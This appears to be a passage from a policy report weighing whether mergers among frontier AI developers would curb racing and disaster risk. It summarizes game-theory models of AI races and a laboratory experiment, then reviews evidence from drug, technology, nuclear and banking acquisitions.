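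Such expectations are harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. In a second version of the model, a firm cannot see its rival's new capabilities until the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm can race in secret for the whole lag and build a lead that its rival can never close, because the rival cannot go faster than full speed either. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Below the lower cutoff, it is impossible even without a lag. Between the two cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough.

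How short the lag must be depends on the hazard. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, firms could keep pacing with a lag of up to about eight years at a hazard of 8%, two years at 6%, and six months at 5.25%. In practice, the relevant lags are probably months, so secrecy would break the arrangement only when the case for pacing was already marginal. But the calculation leaves out accidents inside the company, because it assumes that a hidden AI model can do no harm before deployment.

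*Cooperating against Catastrophe* doesn't cover mergers, but its equations imply what a monopolist would do. A merged company that keeps one frontier laboratory collects the full (1 − *g*)α from racing, because no rival's progress reduces its profit. In the example, it would race at any hazard below 10%, including the range in which two competitors might have paced. A larger profit would not make it more careful, because the loss from a disaster and the gain from racing both grow in proportion to profit.

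### How far rivals go before they stop

That result depends on where profits come from, as a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Only pushing the frontier forward creates a hazard, so the hazard ends once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops keeps selling its existing AI model but loses business if its rival continues. At each moment, a firm weighs the percentage by which further progress would raise its profit against the hazard of making that progress.

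If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier cannot pass the level at which a firm would stop even if it believed that its rival's technology would advance no further. No belief about the competition is more optimistic, so if continuing isn't worthwhile under this one, it is never worthwhile. A firm that stops at this level knows that its rival will notice and, now facing a competitor that really has stopped, will stop too.

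The race also can't end before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm in that position a monopolist. They assume that a stronger rival never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, and may increase it, so the last firm still running has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. The two firms won't stop together before that point, because each would do better by continuing a little longer.

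The gap between the floor and the ceiling shows what competition adds. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows as models improve, and the more advanced firm takes the larger share. With one set of parameters, the floor is 1.9 units of progress and the ceiling is 3.5. The chance of disaster is 44% if the frontier stops at the floor and 78% if it reaches the ceiling.

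A merged company would stop even before that floor. The "monopolist" in the example still has a backward rival with some customers left to take, whereas a company that has absorbed its rival already has the whole prize. The argument for the ceiling also works with more than two firms, so the same formula gives a rough comparison of mergers:

| Firms | Latest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
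|---|---|---|
| Four | 4.1 | 88% |
| Three | 3.9 | 85% |
| Two | 3.5 | 78% |
| One, with the whole prize | 1.0 | 22% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the last merger, which combines two firms into a monopoly. When there are four equal firms, each can take customers from rivals that hold three quarters of the market. When there are two, the rival still holds half, while a monopolist has no rivals to take customers from.

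The benefit of a merger to monopoly disappears in another example, where progress raises a firm's profit by the same percentage however advanced its rival is. Two firms that can observe each other then stop exactly where a monopolist with one laboratory would. A merger to monopoly therefore helps if developers push ahead mainly to win customers from each other, but not if they do so because better models earn more from all customers, since a monopolist would have the same reason to continue.

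#### When nobody can be sure that a rival has stopped

The ceiling can fail if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the risk of disaster continues while the rival keeps racing. If detection takes too long, stopping alone is never worthwhile, and in one equilibrium both firms race until disaster strikes. With fast detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second, so they overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other. Under some further conditions, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the detection lag.

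Slow detection alone may not be much of an obstacle to stopping a race. In a worked example where continued racing would bring disaster after one period on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Firms tolerate such a long lag because they value survival far more than continued racing.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With an average detection lag of two periods, their formulas give these results for the same example:

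- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever.
- Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop will race forever with a probability of at most 4.4%.

These trust requirements are low because the danger in the example is so great. A less dangerous technology would require more trust.

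A modest improvement in monitoring could even make things worse when rivals deeply distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If a firm takes three periods on average to see that its rival has stopped, the two can still stop together at an agreed moment. If the lag falls to one period, each is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop, and no equilibrium avoids disaster. At half a period, the rival would see a stop soon enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

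A monopolist has no rival to observe or distrust, so a merger to monopoly would remove both problems. This is probably the best argument for such a merger in either model. If a merger left two developers, each would still be uncertain about the other.

### Releasing too early, or letting a rival go first

Developers also have to decide when to release a model whose safety they don't yet know. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms, each with a finished model and two periods in which to sell it. A safe model earns a sole seller a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe one causes a disaster, costs the firm a liability payment, and leaves the market. A firm can release its model in the first period and find out whether it is safe, or spend that period testing and then decide whether to release it. A firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than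 half the market when the other follows.

The model compares competing firms with firms that choose their first-period releases to maximise joint profit, which is roughly what a merged owner of both would do. If tests are perfect, the joint owner never releases a model early at an expected loss, because testing gives the same information without the disaster. A competitor may do so to secure the larger share. Suppose the liability is nine times a period's profit, the first mover keeps 75% of the market, and the correlation between the two models' risks is 0.5. The formulas then give:

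| Chance that a model is unsafe | Expected loss from early release | Gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.10 | 0.21 | Both release early |
| 13% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.20 | Both wait |

At 13%, releasing alone isn't worth it. But if the rival releases too, the two firms split the market and each bears half the loss, 0.15, which is less than the gain from not coming second. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Premature release is also more likely when the two models are similar, because both are then more likely to prove safe and compete later.

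The opposite can happen when tests are poor and the models are very similar. Each firm can then learn whether its own model is safe by watching the other's release, so each prefers to let the other take the risk. Suppose the two models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 15% chance of being unsafe. Tests catch three quarters of unsafe models, the first mover keeps 60% of the market and the liability is again nine. Two competitors would both wait, whereas a joint owner would release early and learn from the result.

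A merger would correct both departures from joint profit, but only the first correction clearly helps safety. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would greatly harm society, and later benefits don't count for too much more than early ones, the best outcome is for nobody to release in the first period. Competitors that wait for each other out of self-interest are then doing what is best for society, whereas a merged owner would release sooner.

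Even a monopolist releases at the right time only if it faces the right liability. If a disaster does harm *D* to society, and customers gain *C* for every unit of profit, the liability should be *D*/(1 + *C*). With a harm of 1,000 and a customer gain of 4, the liability should be 200. A monopolist that expects to pay less than this is too willing to release. The model assumes that withdrawing an unsafe product ends the harm, so it fits a faulty commercial system better than one that nobody can shut down.

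### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt if the risk is high enough. In a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other holds back and to defect if the other defects, so mutual restraint can last without enforcement.

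In this argument, winning the race to superintelligence is worth *W*, losing it is worth −*W*, and a disaster is worth −*D* to everybody. Whoever builds the system loses control of it with probability *q*. If nobody builds, everybody gets 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10%. Above the cutoff, a side that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too. But if the rival builds, joining in is still better, because the danger is there anyway and the side that joins might win.

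The difficulty is therefore being confident that rivals will hold back, which gets harder as the number of developers grows. At a risk of 20%, with disaster again nine times as bad, holding back is the better choice for a developer that is at least 44% confident in its rival's restraint. A single rival that is 80% likely to hold back easily meets this threshold. With four such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 41%, close to the 44% threshold.

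Some developers' leaders have described their preferences in much this way, though such statements don't commit them to anything. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

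In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord objects more directly to the idea of a race to the bottom. Ord uses a simple model to argue that companies are unlikely to settle on very low levels of safety, because all of them could do better. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

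Firms can't always reach a better outcome by acting separately. In the crowded field that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, for instance, firms keep racing because dropping out alone offers no protection. Ord's lottery works only if somebody makes the loser leave. A merger could similarly end one of the projects, because the owners of both firms would hold shares in whichever project continued.

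Ord's objection to the word "bottom" is better supported. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop if they can see and trust each other, and in Armstrong's, a leader with any lead takes some precautions. These models predict too little safety much more often than no safety.

The stag hunt argument is also weak because it allows only two choices, to build or not to build. Real developers can also cut their testing by a week. A small cut adds little danger and may still let a developer win the race, so each could be tempted to make one even if none of them would take the whole risk.

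### An AI race in the laboratory

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one competitor. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

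If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

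These rules imply the following expected earnings, in points, for a player in a nine-round race:

| Player's plan and rival's plan | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One unsafe round against always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

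If players could choose only between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, the 60% and 90% games would be stag hunts. Against a safe rival, always playing safe earns 59 points and always playing unsafe earns at most 49, while against an unsafe rival it is better to play unsafe too. But as the last row shows, a player can beat an always-safe rival by taking a single unsafe round, which raises expected earnings to about 100 points at a small risk. Once players have this option, mutual safety is no longer stable without some threat of retaliation.

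From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development an average of 64% of the time in the 10% risk group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The preregistered comparison, between the two higher risks, showed practically no effect (a standardised difference, Cohen's *d*, of −0.03). The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players were somewhat less careful than the others, with differences of 0.34 and 0.32 and corrected *p*-values just under 0.05. Participants' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race.

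The opponent's previous move mattered more. After an unsafe move by the opponent, a participant's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high in a simple statistical model, and between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high in the fullest models. This is an association, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race. Still, it is consistent with the idea that players speed up when their opponents do, which pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends on.

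The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step of a participant's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 26% in one model (*p* = 0.048) and by 21% in another (*p* = 0.11). After a participant's own unsafe move, the relationship seems to disappear or even reverse. In the simplest model that includes race position, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. These analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han describe as exploratory, give some support to the worry that laggards take more risks, but they are a weak basis for predicting the effects of a merger between two followers.

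Every race in the experiment had two players, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people are more careful when they face fewer competitors, or how they treat risks that fall on others.

Older experiments on ordinary markets varied the number of firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, had participants repeatedly choose how much to produce in markets of two, three, four or five firms. Producing less raises the price and profits for all the firms, but each firm gains by producing a little more. Markets with two firms showed some tacit collusion, meaning that firms held back output without an agreement. Markets with three firms tended to produce about what theory predicts when each firm pursues its own profit. Markets with four or five firms never colluded, and some came close to full competition.

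If restraint on AI development works in a similar way, a merger that reduces five developers to four would do little to encourage it, while one that reduces three to two might help. Gan's model also suggests this. But firms in these experimental markets profit from restraint almost immediately, whereas AI developers that hold back give up revenue now to avoid a disaster that may never come. AI developers also see much less of what their rivals are doing.

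## Evidence from acquisitions in other industries

In the models, the effect of a merger depends on whether the acquired company's work stops, continues under the new owner, or moves elsewhere with the people who did it. Too few AI developers have merged to settle this statistically. But economists have tracked thousands of acquisitions of drug makers and technology start-ups, and a smaller group of studies covers how nuclear plants and banks operated when their owners grew or faced more competition.

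### Drug projects that end after a purchase

A company can profit from buying a project and closing it even when the project is worth finishing. Suppose a drug maker earns 10 from an existing drug. A start-up has a competing drug that would cost 1.5 to finish and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the start-up will earn 5 and the drug maker's profit will fall to 6. The start-up expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 = 1, so it keeps developing the drug.

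If the older company owned both drugs, it would earn 12, only 2 more than now, because the new drug would mostly take customers from the old one. Finishing the project would then lose money (0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5), so the company would cancel it. But buying the start-up also spares the company an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2. At any price between 1 and 2, both sides gain from a sale that ends the project. The buyer has less to gain if it already faces several competitors, because many of the new drug's customers would come from those competitors.

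In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for this pattern in 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. Their database records steps such as new trials and patent applications regardless of who owns the drug, so they could follow the same project before and after a sale. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease through the same biological mechanism. About 22% of the projects were acquired, nearly a quarter of them in overlapping purchases.

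After the sale, projects with an overlapping buyer were 23.4% less likely to show any progress in a given year than projects with other buyers. An ordinary project records progress in only one year out of five, so the gap was about four percentage points. The two groups had progressed at similar rates before the sale. Most of the difference came from projects that never progressed again, which suggests that the buyers closed them rather than just slowing them down.

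Cunningham and colleagues tested several more innocent explanations. The effect was larger among start-ups that had only one drug, which would not happen if buyers were just keeping a start-up's best drugs and dropping the rest. Buyers' later drugs did not resemble the ones they had discontinued, which suggests they did not want the underlying chemistry. They do not seem to have wanted the scientists either, since only 22% of the inventors at the acquired companies ever worked for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive.

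In markets with few drugs of the same kind already on sale, acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own portfolio were 36% less likely to progress than other acquired projects. In more crowded markets there was no detectable drop, though the difference between the two kinds of market is only weakly significant for yearly progress, at the 10% level. Buyers with many years left on their own patents, who had more profit to protect, also closed more projects.

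Cunningham and colleagues estimate that only 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Without them, the industry's rate of drug development would have been a little over 4% higher. These acquisitions clustered just below the deal size at which companies must notify the US competition authorities, probably because some buyers were trying to avoid a review.

The long-run effect on the number of projects is less clear, because founders have more reason to start developing a drug if they expect a large company to buy it for threatening its own products. Similarly, paying a high price to shut down one AI developer might encourage investors to fund two more.

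### What technology giants do with the products they buy

Products disappear much more often when the buyer is a large technology company. In *Mergers in the digital economy*, Gautier and Lamesch (2021) traced the 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. By September 2019, the buyers had stopped supplying or updating 105 of the products (60%) under their original names. Another 47 were still running, and the status of the remaining 23 was unclear.

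This share is about ten times the share of killer acquisitions among drug companies, but the two figures measure different things. A product can be discontinued because it failed, because the buyer built its technology into something else, or because the buyer wanted to get rid of it. Gautier and Lamesch found that buyers were about 20 percentage points more likely to shut down a product in their main line of business. Either of the last two motives could explain this, since a company threatened in its main business is also best placed to use new technology there.

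Software products don't come with a standard list of biological mechanisms and trial stages, as drugs do, so it is much harder to tell which ones would have competed. Gautier and Lamesch conclude that their data cannot separate the motives for the acquisitions, but they still want closer scrutiny of these deals. A working-paper version, *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, went further, concluding that only one purchase in the sample might be a killer acquisition.

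Ivaldi, Petit and Unekbas found a different pattern when they followed up large technology companies' acquisitions that the European Commission had investigated. The target's products did not disappear, competitors did not weaken, and entry and innovation did not fall after any of these deals. But the sample is small, and deals that attract a full investigation tend to involve established products that a buyer is unlikely to discard. By contrast, the median company in Gautier and Lamesch's sample was four years old.

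The effect on other companies may matter more for a race. In *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, Affeldt and Kesler (2021) identified 54 mobile apps that the same five giants acquired between 2015 and 2019. The buyers discontinued about half of them. Affeldt and Kesler then looked at similar apps from other developers, which they found through the alternatives that Google's store recommended. To account for general trends, they compared competitors of apps bought early with competitors of apps bought later.

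After an acquisition, the chance that a competing app received an update in a given quarter fell by 2.8 percentage points. Updates that added features also became less common, and fewer new apps entered the affected markets. Developers with several apps moved some of their effort from the affected apps to their other ones. The acquisitions seem more likely to have discouraged competitors than to have pushed them to compete harder, although updates are a crude measure of innovation and an app maker has far less at stake than an AI laboratory.

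If AI developers reacted this way, one large acquisition would slow the followers as well as the acquired company. But followers that give up also extend the leader's lead, and the app study doesn't measure how fast the acquiring company moved afterwards.

#### Purchases of AI companies

Acquired AI products disappear more often than other acquired products. In *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, Bottan and Gautier (2025) followed 56 AI companies that the five Big Tech companies bought between 2015 and 2021. They compared these acquisitions with 327 from all industries in the same years, taken from their earlier *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*.

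| What happened to the product | AI companies | All industries |
|---|---|---|
| Continued under its own brand | 13% | 19% |
| Moved into the buyer's own range | 5% | 12% |
| No longer available, with no announcement | 73% | 48% |
| Buyer announced its closure | 9% | 13% |
| Unknown | 0% | 9% |

The buyers had discontinued 82% of the AI products, compared with 61% of all products. Excluding products whose fate is unknown raises the overall figure to 67% and cuts the gap from 21 points to 15. Bottan and Gautier suggest that buyers of AI companies care more about the technology than the product, or that young AI companies fail more often.

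If the first explanation is right, closing a start-up's product does not necessarily slow the race, because the buyer may have moved the start-up's engineers to work on a frontier model. Almost all of the 56 companies were bought before large language models became a major business, and few of them can have been potential competitors at the frontier.

The five giants now buy fewer start-ups outright. Bottan and Gautier, who define a start-up as a company no more than three years old with at most 50 employees, count 62 such purchases in 2015–2017 and five between 2022 and July 2025. AI's share of the giants' purchases rose from 18% to 29%, but only because their other purchases fell faster than their AI purchases. Stricter competition authorities may be one reason for the decline in start-up purchases. The count also excludes reverse acqui-hires.

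### How many of the acquired staff stay

Companies that buy a start-up for its people often lose many of them within a year. Kim's *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) used American census records to follow 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech start-ups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. He matched them by earnings, age and gender with people the same buyers hired in the ordinary way in the same year.

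In the first year after the deal, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave. Kim suggests that workers in both groups quickly find out whether they fit in, and that those who don't fit in leave early.

The first-year figure probably understates the loss because Kim left out the roughly 10% of acquired workers who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters. If 10 of a start-up's 100 employees leave that early and 34% of the other 90 also leave, the buyer loses about 40. These losses include dismissals as well as resignations, because the records don't distinguish between them. But leavers from the two groups were about equally likely to become unemployed, which is some evidence that mass dismissals don't explain the gap.

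Acquirers seem to have the most trouble keeping the most valuable employees. Kim found that high earners were more likely to leave after an acquisition than their lower-paid colleagues. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, found a similar pattern in more than 30 million résumés, covering two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies. Acquired employees left much more often than comparable hires, and the difference was greater for people with senior jobs or advanced degrees. Departures were most common in important executive, technical and sales roles.

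In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart offers two explanations for why workers leave after an acquisition. People who chose to work at a start-up may not want to work for a large company, and the sale often makes them rich enough to leave. Kim's data support the first explanation. He measured how often each company's former employees had moved on to other young firms, and treated a worker as mismatched if the old employer scored higher on this measure than the new one. Acquired workers with a mismatch were considerably more likely to leave than those without one, but a mismatch made no difference among ordinary hires, who had chosen their employer.

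Kim found that companies got better at keeping staff as they gained experience of buying start-ups. The later, published version of the research, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), found a smaller gap in retention between acquired workers and ordinary hires when the founders stayed together, when employees had been at the start-up for longer, and when the buyer ran it as a separate unit. *Acqui-hires*, a study of acquired teams, found that founders tended to leave early when the buyer's way of absorbing a team didn't suit the kind of knowledge the team had.

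Leaving the acquired team alone is the best way to keep its researchers, but it also keeps two research programmes running under one owner, rather than creating the single careful laboratory that some hope a merger will produce. In the version of Gan's model where each laboratory adds its own risk, this removes most of the benefit of a merger.

Founders also help retain employees. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, examined start-ups whose founders died early, because such deaths are unlikely to be caused by trouble at the company. Employees then became significantly more likely to leave, especially at older and larger start-ups.

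A reverse acqui-hire should therefore work differently from a purchase. The hiring company makes offers to individuals, who can refuse, so those who accept have chosen their new employer and may stay about as long as ordinary hires. The start-up loses its founders and probably many of its remaining staff soon afterwards. If so, hiring a start-up's leaders could weaken it for longer than buying the whole company would, though none of these studies tests that directly.

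In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim found that an acquisition substantially raises the rate at which a start-up's employees leave to start their own companies. He suggests this happens because the new owner has other priorities and leaves their ideas unused. In AI, fewer of these founders may become serious competitors, because a new company also needs chips. Employees can also take their ideas to a competitor that already has chips.

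### Hiring people to keep them from somebody else

A company may want a team it has no good use for. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) models two competing firms and a start-up in an unrelated market, so neither firm can gain by removing the start-up as a competitor. The start-up's team would make one of the firms stronger, by an amount that depends on how well the team and the firm suit each other. One firm discovers the start-up before the other does.

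Suppose two competing firms each earn 100 and a start-up earns 10. A firm that suited the start-up well would earn 120 with it, and the other firm's profit would fall to 85. A firm that suited it badly would earn only 106 with it, less than the 110 that the firm and the start-up earn separately. If a badly suited firm pays 10 for the start-up, it ends up with 96, a loss of 4. If it doesn't buy, its competitor may turn out to be a good match and buy the start-up, which would cost the first firm 15. Buying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the competitor is a good match is above 4/15, or about 27%.

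Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. It's harder to undo than buying up patents or machines, because the owner of an unused patent can license it to a competitor that would use it better. A company doesn't own its employees, so it can't license them. It can only try to keep them, which leaves them in a job where they produce less.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily reduce talent hoarding. As the number of firms rises above two, the incentive to hoard can grow at first, because more firms might make good use of the team. Minority investors can also hoard talent if their stake lets them block a sale to a competitor. Such stakes waste less talent than full purchases, but they happen more often in the model.

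Hoarding would slow AI development, because researchers would spend their time where they contribute less. It would not reduce racing, because firms hoard as part of the race, and a firm that loses access to a good team may cut its tests to compensate. The model also predicts more hiring in good times and sometimes more dismissals in a recession, so a downturn in AI investment could lead firms to dismiss many hoarded researchers at once.

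A different motive is to save on wages. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, show that a company may buy a start-up to shut down its strongest competitor for the same specialists. Suppose a researcher is worth $5 million a year to a large company and $4 million to a start-up, and that the best job elsewhere pays $1 million. The large company must offer at least $4 million while the start-up exists, but only a little over $1 million once it is gone.

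The saving on pay disappears if other employers would pay nearly as much. This probably limits the motive in frontier AI today, because several developers and well-funded new companies compete for the same people. The motive would be stronger if only two or three developers remained. Lower pay might then discourage people from training as AI researchers, but it would also leave the remaining companies with more money for chips.

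The high departure rates are consistent with hoarding, as Benkert and colleagues say, but a clash of cultures could also explain them. They fit the wage theory less well. If buying a start-up left its specialists with no other employer to go to, the best paid would not be the quickest to leave.

### Research after large competitors merge

Mergers of established drug companies are a closer comparison for a merger between two leading AI developers than purchases of start-ups, which offer little evidence about one. In *How Mergers Affect Innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) studied mergers between pharmaceutical companies in Europe and found that research spending and patents fell substantially at the merged companies. Both also fell at competitors that had not merged, most of all in fields where companies did a lot of research.

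That second result matters for racing because competitors seem to have responded to less competition by doing less research themselves. If they had done more to catch a larger opponent, the industry might have moved as fast as before. Their response resembles that of Gan's laboratories, which slow down when there are fewer of them, more than that of a leader that speeds up because two followers have joined forces.

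However, research doesn't fall after every acquisition. Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas (2012) found that companies became more innovative after a multinational bought them. A multinational that buys a local firm usually adds money and customers without removing a close competitor. An AI developer bought by a cloud company may be in a similar position.

As hard disk drive makers merged, their number fell from about a dozen in the mid-1990s to three twenty years later: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) estimates a model of the industry in which companies decide each period whether to merge, innovate, leave or carry on, knowing that the others face the same choices.

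Igami and Uetake found that companies innovate more as a monopoly gives way to a few competitors, but that adding more competitors beyond that point makes little difference. In their simulations of different merger policies, the usual rule of thumb, which blocks mergers once three or fewer companies are left, came close to the best balance. A stricter rule would protect competition but would also make companies less valuable, partly because owners could no longer count on selling a failing one.

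If AI has a similar plateau, only a merger that leaves very few developers would slow the pace noticeably, much as participants showed restraint only in the smallest of Huck and colleagues' experimental markets. Such a merger is also the kind that competition authorities are most likely to object to. Igami and Uetake count slower innovation as a loss, as economists normally do, because buyers want better disk drives sooner, and their calculation doesn't include any risk of disaster from better drives.

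Studies that measure innovation by patents or spending can also show a slowdown when the leading project has sped up. For example, two drug companies that merge can drop one of two similar projects, and their total spending can then fall even if the remaining project gets more money and finishes sooner.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

Evidence on safety itself is rarer. The best evidence comes from American nuclear power, where states began opening electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s. Utilities that had charged regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which sold electricity at market prices. Some buyers built up large fleets of reactors. Critics feared that companies seeking profit would neglect safety.

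Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that changed owners with those that did not, before and after the sales. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the sales and the consolidation that came with them also raised the reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mostly through fewer and shorter outages. So the new owners didn't achieve safety by reducing output. Safety and output largely go together at a nuclear plant, because a fault that shuts down the reactor also stops the income, and an owner paid market prices bears that loss directly.

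Consolidation may have helped, since a company with many reactors can apply the lessons from problems at one plant to all the others and keep specialist teams busy all year. But the reactors moved from regulated to market prices at about the same time as they joined larger fleets, so the improvement in safety is better evidence that profit and routine safety can be compatible than that large owners are safer.

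Evidence from reactor acquisitions is even weaker for the worst accidents, because they are so rare. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year. The chance of no severe accident is about 90%. If new owners doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 82%. Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller incidents, which are a good guide to severe accidents only if both have similar causes.

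### Whether market power makes banks careful

The debate about competition and risk has run longer in banking, and it began with an idea close to the one that a larger developer has more to lose. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American banks had become more likely to fail. For decades, laws had limited competition between banks, which made a banking licence valuable. As those limits loosened, licences lost value and banks had less reason to protect them.

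Suppose, for example, that a bank's future profits are worth *V* to its owners. The bank can make safe loans that earn 5, or gamble on loans that earn 20 half the time and otherwise ruin it. If it is ruined, deposit insurance repays its customers, so the owners lose only *V*. Safe loans are worth 5 + *V* to the owners, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × (20 + *V*). The bank makes the safe loans if *V* is more than 10.

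Keeley used the ratio of a bank's market value to the value of its assets as a sign of market power. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, so the depositors who could lose money thought them safer too. This supports the prediction that firms with more market power take fewer risks, although well-run banks might be both more valuable and safer for reasons unrelated to competition.

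Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that much of a bank's risk comes from what its borrowers do. A bank with little competition charges more interest, and borrowers who owe more have a stronger reason to take risks. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that returns 130 and a risky one that has an 80% chance of returning 135 and otherwise returns nothing.

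| Repayment due | Borrower's gain from the safe project | Expected gain from the risky project | Borrower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 25 | 24 | Safe |
| 115 | 15 | 16 | Risky |

The risky project is worse overall, but a borrower that fails doesn't repay, so a larger debt makes the risky project relatively more attractive. In Boyd and De Nicolò's model, fewer banks therefore lead to more failures.

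Later theory allowed for both effects. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, noted that higher interest rates also bring a bank more income from borrowers who repay, which helps it absorb losses from those who don't. When this income is included, the risk of failure can fall as a monopoly gains its first competitors and then rise as the market becomes crowded. If that is right, the safest market has some competition but is not crowded.

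Evidence from banking is mixed. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006) found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure, in the United States and across a large group of other countries. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), in *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises*, studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found fewer banking crises where a few banks held most of the assets. But they also found more crises in countries whose rules restricted competition. A market with few banks evidently doesn't always have weak competition, and counting AI developers could likewise misjudge how strongly they compete.

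The cleanest test comes from nineteenth-century American banking. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a rule that required new banks to have more capital if their town's population was above a set level. Towns just below and just above that level were otherwise alike, but starting a bank was cheaper below it. Banks in towns with easier entry lent more, took more risk and failed more often. This favours Keeley's view, at a time when there was no federal deposit insurance or central bank to rescue failing banks.

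### What carries over to AI

The findings about staff probably apply best to AI, because researchers at frontier developers also have many outside offers and often become rich when their company is sold. These findings weaken the case for letting a leader buy its closest rival. In the example from Armstrong's race, that merger raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If some of the acquired researchers left for the third developer and raised its capability by 0.1, the lead would be 0.3 and the chance of disaster 40%. The figure of 0.1 is arbitrary, but departures on the scale Kim found could plausibly undo much of the benefit.

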